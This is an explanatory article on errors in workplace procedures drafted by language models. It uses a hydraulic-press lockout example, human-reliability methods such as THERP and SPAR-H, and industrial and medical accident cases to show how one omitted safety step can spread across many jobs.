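# Errors in Procedures Written by Language Models and Followed by People

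## What is a controlled procedure, and where do language models enter?

A procedure is a written sequence of steps for a task. Factories, laboratories, hospitals and power stations rely on procedures so that different people do the same task in the same way, and so that the most experienced workers are not the only ones who know a machine's dangers. In the past few years, people who write procedures have been able to use language models, which are programs that produce text in reply to a request, such as the one behind ChatGPT. A model can write a neat maintenance procedure in seconds, but it can also leave out a step. If an organisation approves that procedure, everyone who does the task will be working from incomplete instructions.

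Procedures go by several names, including standard operating procedure (SOP), which the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2001) defines as written instructions for a routine or repetitive activity in an organisation. *Preparation and Review of Standard Operating Procedures* (EPA, 2019) is a nine-page SOP on how a microbiology laboratory should write its SOPs. It has a number, a revision date, a note of what changed, an approval date, and signature lines for the developer and the reviewer.

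A checklist is shorter and serves people who already know the task but want to be sure they have considered everything important. One example is a forklift driver's start-of-shift card, with boxes for brakes, horn, tyres and forks. A work instruction covers one piece of work in detail, down to the setting on the tool. *Automated Assembly Instruction Generation from CAD Models Using Grounded Large Language Models* (D'Souza, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that calls for four M4 hex bolts, tightened to 2.5 newton-metres.

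Companies draw the lines between these types differently, and it matters more whether the document is controlled. A controlled document is one that an organisation has reviewed, approved and issued, and expects staff to follow. *Digital Procedure Systems for Nuclear Reactors* (Ulrich, Folk and colleagues, 2026) explains that federal quality rules require US nuclear plants to control the review, approval and distribution of procedures, and their use where the work is done. A page that a mechanic prints from a chatbot is not a controlled document, even if it is good.

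### From task to signature

Writers should research a procedure before drafting it. In *Best Practice in Procedure Formatting* (2021), the oil and gas industry group HPOG recommends that the writer watch an operator perform the task at the equipment and talk through it. The writer then lists the actions and decisions involved and marks the safety-critical steps, which can lead directly to serious harm if omitted. Task analysis then breaks the task down in increasing detail. An older US Department of Energy standard for procedure writers, DOE (1992), also puts research first. Its six steps for assembling a procedure's basis include finding out how the facility is configured and analysing the process.

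Drafting starts only after that, and the draft then goes through two kinds of checking that people often confuse. Verification is checking the procedure on paper against equipment data, hazards and rules. Validation is trying it out with the people and equipment it is meant for, to see whether it works. HPOG asks for both. Engineers and users review the draft, ideally as a group, and a worker in the field performs each step exactly as written. The group also reviews any changes it makes.

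Once the reviewers sign off, the organisation issues the procedure and trains or briefs the people who will use it. HPOG emphasises the first weeks of use and suggests printing a comment table in the procedure, with a column for the step number. Any change prompted by those comments goes back through technical and usability review. The organisation then reviews and revises the procedure periodically for as long as the task exists.

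Approval and issue give the document its authority, so that a supervisor can hold a worker to it, and training makes following it a habit. None of these stages adds a missing step. The ​content comes from the task analysis, and review and validation can catch what the analysis missed. A procedure with all its signatures can therefore still be wrong.

A fluent draft tempts people to shorten the stages that supply and test a procedure's content. Someone starting from a blank page has to find out what the steps are, usually by going to look at the machine, whereas a model's draft already has steps, in the house format and with the right verbs. The walk-through then seems redundant, technical review becomes just reading the text, and validation feels like a formality because the text reads as though somebody had already tried it. This is an inference from how the work is organised, not a measured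 effect, but it is the main reason to look at the life cycle before the models.

Ulrich and colleagues, at Idaho National Laboratory, describe the approval side in detail. They converted three paper procedures for DOME, a test bed for very small nuclear reactors, into digital ones that an operator runs on a screen. They also interviewed procedure writers, operations staff, records managers, IT architects and the software vendor. Even where the paper version was clear, the writers had to decide how to group steps, where the procedure should branch and what the operator must acknowledge.

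Some of those decisions did not show in a printout. Ulrich and colleagues warn that reviewers who work from a static copy may approve an incomplete picture of the procedure. They also ask which procedures change when somebody edits a shared block of steps, and who reviews those procedures. The project was a proof of concept that did not measure operators' performance or involve drafting by language models. The warning still applies to procedures that language models draft, because reviewers can approve only what they can see, and they cannot see a step that is missing from the page.

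### A press with pressure left in it

Suppose a fitter has to replace a seal on a hydraulic press. In the press, a motor drives a pump that pressurizes oil, and the oil pushes a ram down onto the workpiece. Many presses also have an accumulator, a vessel that stores oil under pressure so that the ram can draw on it quickly. The accumulator and the lines can stay under pressure after the motor stops, so if the fitter loosens the wrong connection, oil may jet out or the ram may move.

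The standard protection is lockout: isolating a machine from its energy sources and locking it off before anyone works on it. In the United States the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) sets the minimum in *The control of hazardous energy (lockout/tagout)*, which lawyers cite as 29 CFR 1910.147. Paragraph (d) fixes six elements and their order. For the press they come to this:

1. **Prepare.** Know what kinds of energy the press holds, how much, and how to control them.
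2. **Shut down.** Stop the press in the normal, orderly way.
3. **Isolate.** Open the disconnect switch that feeds the pump motor. (A push button does not count as an isolating device.)
4. **Apply locks.** Fix a lock that holds the switch in the off position.
5. **Release stored energy.** Bleed the pressure from the accumulator and the lines, and block the ram so that it cannot drop.
6. **Verify isolation.** Before starting work, confirm that the press is isolated and holds no hazardous energy.

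Suppose a safety officer asks a language model for a lockout procedure for this press, and the draft omits the step that releases stored hydraulic pressure. The five remaining steps are correct and numbered consecutively, so the numbering doesn't reveal the gap. The last step is to verify isolation, which a fitter may well do by pressing the start button. The motor stays off, which confirms that the electrical supply is locked out, but the oil may still be under pressure.

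The press is still energized at that point under OSHA's definitions, which cover any machine that contains residual or stored energy, even when nothing feeds it, and which list hydraulic energy as a source. OSHA lets employers do without a written lockout procedure only if eight conditions hold, and one of them is that the machine has no potential for stored energy that could endanger employees. A press with a charged accumulator does not meet that condition, so the faulty draft leaves out a hazard that would by itself have made a written procedure compulsory.

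OSHA also requires an authorised employee who does not use the procedure to inspect it at least once a year and correct any "deviations or inadequacies". Employees must be retrained when the procedure changes. These requirements are a real safeguard, but a gap that gets past approval can remain for a year before the rule requires anyone to check.

### What the page leaves out and what the fitter leaves out

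Human-factors specialists distinguish work as imagined from work as done. HPOG defines work as imagined as what engineers, planners and managers believe should happen under ideal circumstances, and work as done as what people do with the equipment, time and resources they have. A procedure is work as imagined in written form. Workers depart from it by skipping lines that take time for no visible benefit and by adding things it lacks.

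An experienced fitter using the faulty press procedure might bleed the accumulator anyway, out of habit. Doing a needed step that the procedure omits is called compensation. It keeps the fitter safe but leaves the procedure uncorrected. HPOG advises finding such informal methods and writing them into the procedure where they are safe. A language model cannot find them itself, because it works from its training text and what the user supplies. If nobody at the plant has written a habit down, the draft will omit it unless somebody adds it.

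The other distinction is between a worker's error and an error in the procedure. A job is one instance of carrying out a procedure. A slip is a worker's own error on one job while following a sound procedure. For example, a tired fitter might forget to bleed the accumulator even though the sound six-step procedure hangs beside the press. The next fitter will probably remember. An omission is a step, warning, condition or value that the procedure needs but does not contain. A fitter who carefully follows every line of the faulty draft can still open a pressurised connection.

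A slip by the fitter and an omission in the document can cause the same injury, but they need different remedies. Rest, supervision and practice all reduce slips. When the document omits a step, practice makes things worse, because each round of training teaches the fitter to go straight from the lock to the seal.

### How much of this writing do models do?

The available figures on use measure only activities related to controlled procedures. The most widely quoted figure, from Chatterji and colleagues (2025), is that how-to advice accounts for about 8.5% of ChatGPT conversations. Chang, Lo and colleagues (2026) cite it in *How2Everything* as a reason for testing how well models write steps. The figure shows that people commonly ask models for instructions, but not how many of those instructions become controlled procedures. According to *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI keeps its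 categories coarse so that they stay stable across hundreds of millions of conversations, and categories this coarse don't separate recipes from lockout sheets.

Chambers, Anderson and colleagues (2025) collected 247 industrial uses of AI across 14 sectors for *Understanding How Industry Uses AI in HSE-Regulated Sectors*, a study from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE). Of these, 150 came from an anonymous survey that ran from August to November 2024, and the rest came from the regulator's own staff. The largest specific class was generating health and safety documents, at 25.1%, or about 62 uses. This class includes operating procedures, risk assessments and policies, and the study does not count them separately.

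There are other reasons to treat the figure with caution. Respondents selected themselves, mostly through LinkedIn, and an automatic classifier sorted their descriptions with 87% accuracy on a sample of 100. The percentage is also a share of reported uses, not of companies. Still, Chambers and colleagues establish that firms in hazardous industries were already drafting safety documents with language models two years ago. Models have improved a great deal since then, and use has very likely grown.

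Surveys differ on how widely safety professionals use AI. In February and March 2026, Wolters Kluwer and the National Safety Council surveyed 1,053 US safety leaders for *The Safety Shift* (2026). Of these, 20% reported extensive use of AI in their safety programmes, 62% reported moderate or limited use, and 2% reported none. A British survey by the training provider Astutis, reported in FMJ's *Safety professionals warn of AI over-reliance risk as adoption accelerates*, found that only one safety professional in ten was actively using AI. The questions may explain part of the gap, since a senior manager describing a whole organisation is more likely to find some use of AI than an individual describing a day's work. Wolters Kluwer also sells safety software, which is a reason for some caution about its figures. Neither result separates writing procedures from other uses of AI.

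Researchers have built systems for that purpose. *AI-Powered Standard Operating Procedure Generation and Optimization Using Large Language Models* (Mallouhy, Alqahtani and Lardhi, 2026) describes one for chemistry laboratories. The user picks sections, such as safety guidelines or calibration steps, and the system retrieves passages from equipment manuals and scientific literature for the model to work from. Its developers say that retrieval minimizes invented content and saves a lot of time.

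D'Souza and colleagues instead start from a computer-aided design (CAD) model of a product. Ordinary software works out the order of assembly. The language model then writes one sentence per step, using only the part names, quantities, torques and warnings attached to that step. Automatic checks raise flags, and nobody can export the manual until a person has cleared the required flags. On a built-in example with six parts, the run took about half a minute, and the bolt quantity and torque were correct in the manual. One check attached an electrical warning to a plain metal bracket because the part's name contained the word "motor".

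That design is sensible, but it can still let an omission through. The rules forbid the model to add safety advice beyond the warnings already on record, which stops it from inventing hazards. If the engineering record for the press had no entry for stored pressure, the same rule would keep the release step out of the manual. A part's name might still trigger a pressure warning, or a human reviewer might know to ask. D'Souza and colleagues also have a language model check each sentence for missing safety information, but that model receives only the sentence, the part names and the existing warnings, so it would have to infer the stored pressure from those.

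Vendors and enthusiasts promise much more than anyone has measured. Occupational Health & Safety's *Safety Workers Using Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a trade-press article, lists products from the software firm VelocityEHS that flag hazards in job descriptions and suggest controls. Michigan Tech, a US university, says in slides from August 2026 that drafting and formatting can be cut from 12 to 15 days to one, a saving of about 90%, and offers outlines of SOPs "within seconds". In the British regulator's database, one respondent reports that GPT-4 produces safety documents with more than 90% accuracy, but the entry doesn't explain what counted as accurate and lists "N/A" under assurance. Even a document that is 90% accurate could omit a critical step, such as releasing pressure. The respondent does say that management analyses every document and that the firm doesn't use the model for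 high-risk operations.

Everyday use is more modest and often begins with revision. In *Making Safety Communication Understandable*, Brundage (2026) writes as a safety specialist at a Cargill beef plant in South Carolina, where two people look after the safety of 350 employees. ChatGPT cut the time to write a policy from three days to one, and Brundage checked a plain-language radiation policy against the legislation before using it. Brundage also had AI merge 50 nearly identical job procedures into one, and was pleased with how well it found the differences between them. Merging deserves more care than it usually gets. If one machine in fifty has an accumulator, the instruction to bleed it appears in only one of the fifty documents, so it looks like clutter and could be dropped.

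## What do workers do when the procedure is wrong?

When an organisation issues a procedure with a step missing, the worker doing the job is the last person who can catch the gap. The worker can follow the procedure as written, do the missing step anyway, or stop and ask. Researchers know a fair amount about how often people skip a written step but much less about how often they add a missing one, and most of the figures in use for the latter are expert estimates.

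Investigators of serious events often find faulty procedures. Kelly and Boring (2009), in *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, a training course for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), reproduce two counts from nuclear plants. The first covers 40 of the inspection teams that the NRC sends out after significant events. Procedures contributed to the human error in 65% of those cases, against 40% for training and 83% for management and organisation. (One case could fall under several headings.)

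The second count covers 37 operating events. It separates active errors, which trigger an event immediately, from latent errors, which are already in the system but unnoticed. Inadequate procedures account for 18 latent errors and only one active error, as one would expect, since a fault in a document exists before anyone follows it. Neither count can be used to calculate a failure rate, because nobody recorded the jobs on which workers dealt successfully with a bad procedure.

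### Skipping a step that is on the page

The classic method for estimating the probability of such errors is THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, which Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann developed for nuclear power plants. Sandia National Laboratories' *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications* (1983) sets out the method and its estimated error probabilities. An analyst breaks a task into steps, looks up the probability of each error, adjusts it for stress and other conditions, and combines the results on a branching tree. Bell and Swain (1983) explain the process with worked exercises in *A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants*.

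THERP gives these chances that a worker will skip any one written item:

| Length of procedure | With check-off boxes | Without check-off boxes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 items or fewer | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| More than 10 items | 0.003 | 0.01 |

Each figure has an error factor of 3. Dividing and multiplying the figure by 3 is meant to give roughly the 5th and 95th percentiles, so an estimate of 0.01 has a range of about 0.003 to 0.03.

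The boxes help only if workers tick each one as they finish that step. Many people do several steps and then tick several boxes, and THERP treats them as if they had no boxes. Bell and Swain have analysts assume a 0.5 chance of improper use when they know nothing else about a plant. Asaf Degani and Earl Wiener, who studied airline checklists for NASA around 1990, saw pilots do something similar. One pilot would call out several items together and the other would answer them together, although the checklist called for one response at a time.

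One of Bell and Swain's exercises shows how the figures combine. Once a month an operator tests a nuclear plant's emergency diesel generator. Near the end of the procedure, step 4.7 is to verify that the generator is set to start automatically. If the operator has left it on manual and skips that step, it will not start when the plant needs it. The procedure has more than ten items and has check-off boxes. There are three routes to the error:

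- The operator doesn't use the written procedure (0.05) and forgets the step when working from memory (0.05). This gives 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025.
- The operator uses the procedure (0.95), misuses the boxes (0.5) and skips the step (0.01). This gives 0.00475.
- The operator uses the procedure (0.95), uses the boxes properly (0.5) and still skips the step (0.003). This gives 0.001425.

The sum is 0.008675, which Bell and Swain round to 0.009, or a little under one test in a hundred. More than a quarter of the total comes from the 5% of tests in which the operator does not use the procedure.

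Bell and Swain then add a second operator, whom the supervisor sends to check the switch. They estimate a 0.06 chance that this check fails, mostly because the second operator expects the switch to be in the right position and so may "see" it there. The check reduces the chance of an uncorrected error to 0.00054, a seventeenth of what it was, but they warn that adding a checker usually brings a smaller gain. In another exercise, on a pump test, a supervisor signs the completed form. They do not count this as reducing the chance of error, because the supervisor's signature confirms only that the operator has signed.

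The position of step 4.7 also matters. It comes just after the operator tells the maintenance department that the test is complete. The psychologist James Reason argued in *Combating omission errors through task analysis and good reminders* (2002) that some steps are easy to omit, including those that come after the main goal has been reached and those that nothing earlier in the task prompts. He gave the example of people who collect their photocopies but leave the last page of the original under the lid. The Reactor Safety Study, a 1970s US assessment of nuclear accident risk, similarly assigned a higher probability to forgetting to put a valve back after maintenance (0.01) than to forgetting an item in the middle of a procedure (0.003).

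On the hydraulic press, the step that releases stored pressure has one of Reason's warning signs because nothing in sight prompts the fitter to bleed the accumulator. The motor is off, the lock is on, and the machine is quiet. People would therefore be relatively likely to skip this step even if the procedure included it. A fitter whose procedure omits it will also see little on the machine to reveal the error.

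### Supplying a step that is missing

THERP is of little direct use when the writer has left out a step. Its omission figures apply to skipping a written item, and Bell and Swain explain that analysts only occasionally consider actions outside the scope of the procedure.

One of their figures, the 0.05 chance that an operator working without the written procedure forgets a step, can still serve as a rough guide. A fitter who bleeds the accumulator although the sheet doesn't mention it is also relying on memory. Suppose that a fitter who knows about the step forgets it one time in twenty, and that one who doesn't know about it never does it.

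The chance that a fitter skips a step listed on a six-item sheet without boxes is 0.003. If the step is missing from the sheet but every fitter knows about it, the chance rises to 0.05, about 17 times as high. If four fitters in five know about it, the chance is 1 − 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.24, and if only one in five knows, it is 0.81. The result depends far more on the share of fitters who know about the step than on the borrowed 0.05. That share isn't in any handbook, but a plant could find it out by asking its fitters.

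SPAR-H (Standardized Plant Analysis Risk-Human Reliability Analysis), a simpler method that Idaho National Laboratory developed for the NRC, does have an entry for defective procedures. The analyst starts with a base error probability, 0.001 for carrying out an action and 0.01 for diagnosis (working out what is going on), and multiplies it by eight factors, such as stress, available time and experience. In the worksheets that Kelly and Boring reprint, the multiplier is 1 for a normal procedure, 5 for one that is available but poor, 20 for an incomplete one and 50 for one that is not available.

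The faulty press procedure fits the "incomplete" rating. If releasing the pressure counts only as an action, the chance of failure is 0.001 × 20 = 0.02. That would mean that 98 fitters in 100 release the pressure without being told to, which is hard to believe. But the fitter first has to realise that the oil is still under pressure, which is a diagnosis with a chance of failure of 0.01 × 20 = 0.2. SPAR-H adds the two parts, so the total is 0.22, eleven times the result if the analyst counts only the action.

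The worksheets also give multipliers for experience. High experience halves both parts. Low experience multiplies the action by 3 and the diagnosis by 10. For a novice's diagnosis, plain multiplication gives 0.01 × 20 × 10 = 2, which cannot be a probability. The worksheets contain a correction that keeps the result below 1, although they call for it only when three or more factors are adverse. With a base probability B and a combined multiplier M, the corrected probability is

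P = (B × M) / (B × (M − 1) + 1).

For the novice this comes to 2 / 2.99, or 0.67. Applied to the press, with everything except the procedure and the fitter's experience at its normal setting, the worksheets give these chances of failure:

| Fitter's experience | Realising that pressure remains | Releasing it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| Ordinary | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
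| Low | 0.67 | 0.06 | 0.73 |

"Barely adequate" time also carries a multiplier of 10 for diagnosis, so a hurried fitter with ordinary experience has the same 0.67 chance of missing the pressure as a novice with time to spare. Such a shortage of time seems plausible for a breakdown on a night shift, when a production manager is waiting for the press.

### How far the numbers rest on judgement

Bell and Swain acknowledge that most of these figures are estimates, and they describe a "dearth of actuarial data" on human error. Most of the estimates in the handbook are extrapolated from tasks outside nuclear plants that seemed to call for similar behaviour. The ranges around them are also subjective, and Bell and Swain warn readers not to treat them as statistical confidence limits. They advise analysts who find better data to use it instead.

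The figures also apply to normal operation, with an average level of administrative control and qualified staff who have at least six months in the job. A newly hired fitter in a small factory meets few of those conditions. Bell and Swain use the 0.5 chance that people misuse check-off boxes when they know nothing more. The right figure might be much lower for a well-run plant and higher for a badly run one.

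SPAR-H has a similar weakness. Boring and Blackman, of Idaho National Laboratory, consider it reliable and easy to use, but they set out to trace where its multipliers came from because its source documents do not explain this clearly. Many of the multipliers go back to THERP, so agreement between the two methods about a job is weak confirmation.

The methods are most useful for comparing situations. Few specialists would dispute that an incomplete procedure is worse than a clumsy one, or that inexperience and haste make either more dangerous. It is less certain that 20 is the right multiplier for an incomplete procedure, and for a missing safety-critical step the multiplier probably varies enormously with the step. Leaving out a reminder to switch on the lights does no harm because every worker will notice the dark, but nothing similar alerts workers to stored pressure when the step for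 releasing it is missing.

### Who notices the gap

*Missing Steps/Content/Situation Not Covered*, a page of guidance for accident investigators from the risk consultancy ABS Group, gives an example similar to that of the press. An operator failed to check the strength of the caustic solution in a neutraliser, and a severe decomposition and release of chlorine followed. The procedure did not include this check, although most experienced operators made it. ABS Group does not name the plant or the date, so the example is better as an illustration than as evidence. It still shows how workers who compensate for a gap in a procedure can keep it from being noticed. As long as the operators on shift knew about the check, the plant ran normally and nobody had a reason to look at the procedure.

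In another of ABS Group's examples, the entire instruction was to "replace the pump". The writer left the many actions this involved to the mechanic's skill, and the mechanic performed one of them, an electrical lockout, incorrectly. An experienced mechanic might not notice anything missing from that instruction, because to them "replace" already means the whole sequence. This is one reason experts are poor judges of whether a procedure is complete enough for a beginner.

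Workers who know enough to catch an error may still miss it if nothing makes them suspicious. Bell and Swain describe a technician who has to readjust three amplifiers at a nuclear plant against a reference voltage. If the technician sets the reference wrongly, all three amplifiers end up wrong. Each will need a large adjustment, but the technician expects that, since bad calibration was the reason for the job. Even an experienced technician therefore has no cue that something is wrong.

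A radiotherapy case in Kelly and Boring's course material shows how a cue can lead someone to recheck their work. In November 1991 a patient was about to receive a fifth and final treatment for cancer of the nasal septum. The physicist who had run the first four sessions was away. A second physicist picked up another patient's chart by mistake, programmed the machine from it, and confirmed with a resident physician that the printout matched the chart. They matched because both were for the wrong patient. After treatment began, an observer happened to ask how long it would last. The resident said about a minute and a half, but the physicist said more than 400 seconds, so the resident went back to the chart.

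The paper check had compared two documents that contained the same error. The resident's own idea of how long the treatment should take exposed the error. Likewise, a fitter who remembers oil spraying from a similar press can check the procedure against that experience, unlike one who learned the job from the procedure.

Workers can also dismiss a cue that something is wrong. In another case from the same material, in November 1992, staff were treating an 82-year-old woman by passing a small radioactive source through five catheters. They could not place it in the fifth catheter and stopped the treatment. Three technologists and the physician knew that a radiation alarm in the room was flashing, but they assumed the monitor was faulty, reset it and sent the patient back to her nursing home without using the portable survey meter they had. The source was still inside her and stayed there for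 almost four days. She died on 21 November, and the NRC's medical consultant judged that the radiation had probably contributed to her death.

The staff in that case ignored both an alarm and a meter, which suggests that workers may not notice a hazard even when there are signs of it. People trying to finish a job tend to pick the explanation that lets them finish it. The case does not show the effect of a missing instruction, since the staff had both warnings.

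### An accident that experience did not prevent

In June 2013 an explosion and fire at the Williams olefins plant in Geismar, Louisiana, killed two workers, and 167 people reported injuries. The US Chemical Safety Board traced the explosion to a reboiler, a heat exchanger that boils the liquid at the bottom of a distillation tower. The plant originally ran its two reboilers together, but engineers later fitted valves so that one could run while the other stood by. When its valves were closed, the standby reboiler had no open path to the tower's pressure-relief valve.

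Over time, liquid propane collected in the standby reboiler. On the day of the accident, the flow of hot water that heated the reboilers dropped, and an operations supervisor went to find out why. The supervisor apparently suspected that the working reboiler was fouled, and opened the hot-water valves to the standby one. The propane warmed and expanded but had no outlet, and the steel shell burst within minutes.

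The CSB listed several failures in how the company had managed the change to the valves, including that it had neither analysed the hazards of that day's work nor developed a procedure for it. As with the press, energy was trapped in equipment that looked idle, but here the person at the valves was a supervisor who knew the plant. Experience protects workers only against hazards that they have met or that somebody has explained to them. In years of work there, the supervisor had apparently never learned that the standby reboiler could contain propane, and so had no habit that could make up for the missing procedure.

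### Should workers obey the procedure or adapt it?

Safety specialists disagree about whether workers should always follow a written procedure. Andrew Hale and David Borys describe two positions in *Working to rule, or working safely?* (2013), a review of research on safety rules. On the view they call Model 1, experts work out the safest way to do a task in advance, write it down, and expect workers to follow it. Departures are violations, and managers should prevent them. On Model 2, no written rule can cover every situation, so skilled workers treat procedures as a resource, and part of their skill is knowing when a procedure doesn't fit.

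Solid evidence supports the first view. Kelly and Boring cite an NRC review of crane operations at nuclear plants from 1968 to 2002, which found that human performance played a part in an average of 73% of incidents. Failure to follow procedures was among the largest human contributors. Written rules also record knowledge that workers can't gain from their own experience. Most fitters, for example, will never see an accumulator fail, and they shouldn't have to see one to know about the hazard.

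Another argument for obeying procedures is that people can gradually come to accept unsafe practices. Kelly and Boring's course material includes an article by Sharon Beder on the Challenger space shuttle, which broke apart in 1986 after seals in a booster rocket failed. Engineers had found damage to these seals after three of the five flights in 1984 and eight of the nine in 1985. Because each flight had returned safely, managers came to treat the damage as acceptable. A shortcut on a factory floor can become normal in the same way, since each job that goes well makes the shortcut seem safe.

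Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher and leading critic of the first view, argues that blaming workers for departing from procedures reflects a misunderstanding of the problem. In *Failure to adapt or adaptations that fail* (2003), he describes two kinds of failure. People may stick to a procedure when the situation calls for something else, or depart from it without knowing enough to do so safely. Telling workers to follow the rules makes the first failure more likely, and telling them to use their judgement makes the second more likely.

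Workers also often depart from procedures, usually with good intentions. Nick McDonald and colleagues surveyed aircraft maintenance technicians in Europe around 2000, and about a third said they had done their most recent task differently from the official method. Bell and Swain, whose method uses the written procedure as its baseline, assume that people who deliberately depart from it think their own way is safer, cheaper or quicker, or that the written way is unnecessary. In one of their examples, an emergency procedure sends operators to a separate procedure for cooling down the reactor, but the operators told the analysts they probably wouldn't look at the separate procedure.

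The explosion at BP's Texas City refinery in March 2005, which killed 15 people and injured 180, can be used as evidence by both sides of the debate over obeying procedures. Operators restarting a distillation tower pumped liquid in for about three hours while the outlet stayed shut. The tower overfilled, and flammable liquid escaped from a vent stack and ignited. The written start-up procedure called for automatic control to hold the liquid level at the middle of the instrument's range. A supporter of obedience can fairly say that following it would have prevented the overflow.

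The CSB found that operators had run the level too high in most start-ups over the previous five years because they feared that a low level would damage the furnace that heated the liquid. Managers had not updated the procedure to reflect this practice, yet they certified it as current every year. The operators were adapting to a real problem that the procedure did not solve, but their adaptation created a danger that their instruments did not show, because the level gauge could not measure above its range. Disciplining one crew would not have fixed the procedure or the furnace problem for the next crew.

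### Testing both views on the press

A procedure that lacks a step is a problem for the first view, because following the procedure is what hurts the fitter. A manager who checks the job against the document will find nothing wrong. Defenders of the first view can rightly answer that the organisation should have written a better procedure, but that doesn't protect the fitter in the meantime.

The second view works better for an experienced fitter, who bleeds the accumulator and avoids injury. It works much worse for a beginner, who has only the document and no other knowledge on which to base a judgement. A fitter with partial knowledge may be in the most danger. Such a fitter might suspect that some pressure is left and decide to loosen the fitting slowly to let it out. That is Dekker's second kind of failure, an adaptation by someone who doesn't know enough to make it safely.

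Discipline affects what the organisation learns from the job. If a plant punishes every departure from the written steps, an experienced fitter can sensibly either stop bleeding the accumulator, since the document doesn't include it, or keep doing it and tell nobody. Stopping is dangerous, and keeping quiet leaves the procedure uncorrected. The procedure can also stay uncorrected at a relaxed plant, because if nobody minds what fitters add or leave out, they have no reason to report the addition. This is an argument about incentives, and neither THERP nor SPAR-H has a figure for the effect. SPAR-H has a factor for work processes, but its scale runs only from good to poor.

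Hale and Borys try to combine the two views. They would keep written rules, especially for beginners and for hazards that people rarely meet, but they want organisations to treat departures as information about the rules and to revise the rules with the people who use them. For the press, this suggests that a fitter should be free to add a precaution on the spot and report it afterwards, but should need someone else's agreement before leaving out a written one. Extra precautions can do harm, but trying to bleed a press unnecessarily usually takes only a few minutes, whereas someone can lose a hand if the press isn't bled when it needs to be.

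Such a policy still depends on somebody knowing that the step is missing. At the chlorine plant in ABS Group's example, experienced operators had a habit that made up for the missing step. When a language model drafts a procedure for a newly installed machine, workers have no such habits to rely on, and the first people to use the procedure may all be new to the machine, even if they have worked in the trade for years.

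## How does one missing step spread?

A fitter who forgets to bleed the press puts one job at risk. If the sheet beside the press omits the step, every job is at risk until somebody corrects the sheet. Four quantities give a first estimate of the damage:

- *q*, the chance that a draft lacks a safety-critical step
- *d*, the chance that review finds the gap before the procedure goes out
- *c*, the chance that a worker compensates on any one job
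- *N*, the number of jobs people do from the procedure before somebody discovers the fault

A faulty procedure reaches the shop floor with probability q(1 − d). On each job after that, the worker leaves the step out with probability 1 − c. If an unsafe job is one on which nobody does the missing step, whether or not anyone gets hurt, then the expected number of unsafe jobs is

q(1 − d)(1 − c)N.

This example uses q = 0.05, d = 0.6, c = 0.9 and N = 2,000, all assumed values chosen for easy arithmetic. One draft in twenty lacks the step and review misses two gaps in five, so a faulty procedure goes out in 0.05 × 0.4 = 2% of cases. Each one leads to 0.1 × 2,000 = 200 unsafe jobs. The average over all cases, faulty and sound, is 0.02 × 200 = 4 unsafe jobs.

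Now suppose that the procedure is sound but workers slip, independently of each other, on 0.002 of jobs. Over 2,000 jobs that is also 4 unsafe jobs on average. The two situations have little else in common:

| Over 2,000 jobs | Independent slips | Possible fault in the document |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of unsafe jobs | 4 | 4 |
| Standard deviation | about 2 | about 28 |
| Chance of no unsafe job at all | about 2% | about 98% |
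| Chance of more than 100 | practically zero | about 2% |

The standard deviation for the slips is √(2,000 × 0.002 × 0.998), or about 2. For the document, nearly all the variation comes from whether it contains the fault, so the standard deviation is roughly 200 × √(0.02 × 0.98), or 28.

Most plants would see between one and eight slips, so an average of four describes them fairly well. The document also causes an average of four unsafe jobs per plant, but forty-nine plants in fifty would see none and the fiftieth would see about 200, all with the same cause. A manager can therefore use the plant's own records to estimate the rate of slips and check whether more training reduces it, but can infer very little from a clean record about whether the next procedure is missing a step.

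The average number of injuries is nearly all that matters to an insurer with thousands of unrelated procedures, but a company whose procedures can all share one fault also has to consider how far the total could exceed the average. Suppose a company has 100 procedures, each used for about 200 jobs and each with its own separate 2% chance of a fault. The average is 400 unsafe jobs and the standard deviation is about 280, which is large but manageable. Now suppose there is instead a 2% chance that the same omission gets into all 100 procedures, because they share a template or were written by a model that tends to miss the same step. The average is still 400, but the standard deviation is about 2,800, and the company has a 2% chance of about 20,000 unsafe jobs.

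The formula also treats review and compensation as unrelated, which probably underestimates the risk. An omission that is hard to see on paper is often hard to see at the machine as well. Suppose half of all omissions are obvious, and reviewers catch 90% of them and workers always compensate for the rest. The other half are obscure, and reviewers catch 30% and workers compensate 80% of the time. The averages are still d = 0.6 and c = 0.9, but the expected number of unsafe jobs rises from 4 to 7, all from obscure omissions.

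### Why discovery can take years

N is the least certain of the four quantities because it depends on luck. Leaving out the release step does no harm on a day when the press holds no pressure. Suppose pressure stays trapped in 1 job in 100, and one worker in ten omits the unwritten step. Both happen in 1 job in 1,000, so the first dangerous job comes after about 1,000 jobs on average, or four years at a plant that does the job 250 times a year. The plant would have a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 jobs without incident and a 14% chance of getting through 2,000.

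Better compensation makes the wait longer. If 99 workers in 100 bleed the press unprompted, the average wait is 10,000 jobs, or forty years. That is good for the fitters, who get hurt less often. But if an accident is the only thing that can reveal the fault, the number of unsafe jobs before discovery doesn't change at all. Each unsafe job has the same 1-in-100 chance of meeting trapped pressure, so on average there will be 100 of them, spread over four years or over forty. (The assumed N of 2,000 fits a plant where only every second coincidence leads anyone back to the document. The rest of the time, somebody wipes up the oil and blames the hose.)

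A missing prompt in hospital software can go unnoticed for years. In *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016) investigated four faults in the automatic reminders that doctors saw at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. One reminder suggested a yearly thyroid test for patients on the heart drug amiodarone. In November 2009 somebody changed the drug's internal code from 40 to 7099, but nobody updated the reminder. It kept working for patients already on the drug, whose records still had the old code, so the number of reminders fell only gradually. One of the investigators found the fault by chance in February 2013, when the reminder did not appear during a demonstration. By then the software had failed to show about 9,774 reminders.

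That discovery led the team to plot the firing rates of all 201 active reminders. They found that a reminder to test two-year-olds for lead had not fired for 850 days, while the matching reminders for children aged one, three and four fired as usual. Somebody had apparently added two conditions to the two-year-olds' reminder by accident. The team estimated that about 176,700 reminders were missing, but far fewer children were affected, because the same reminder can appear many times for one child.

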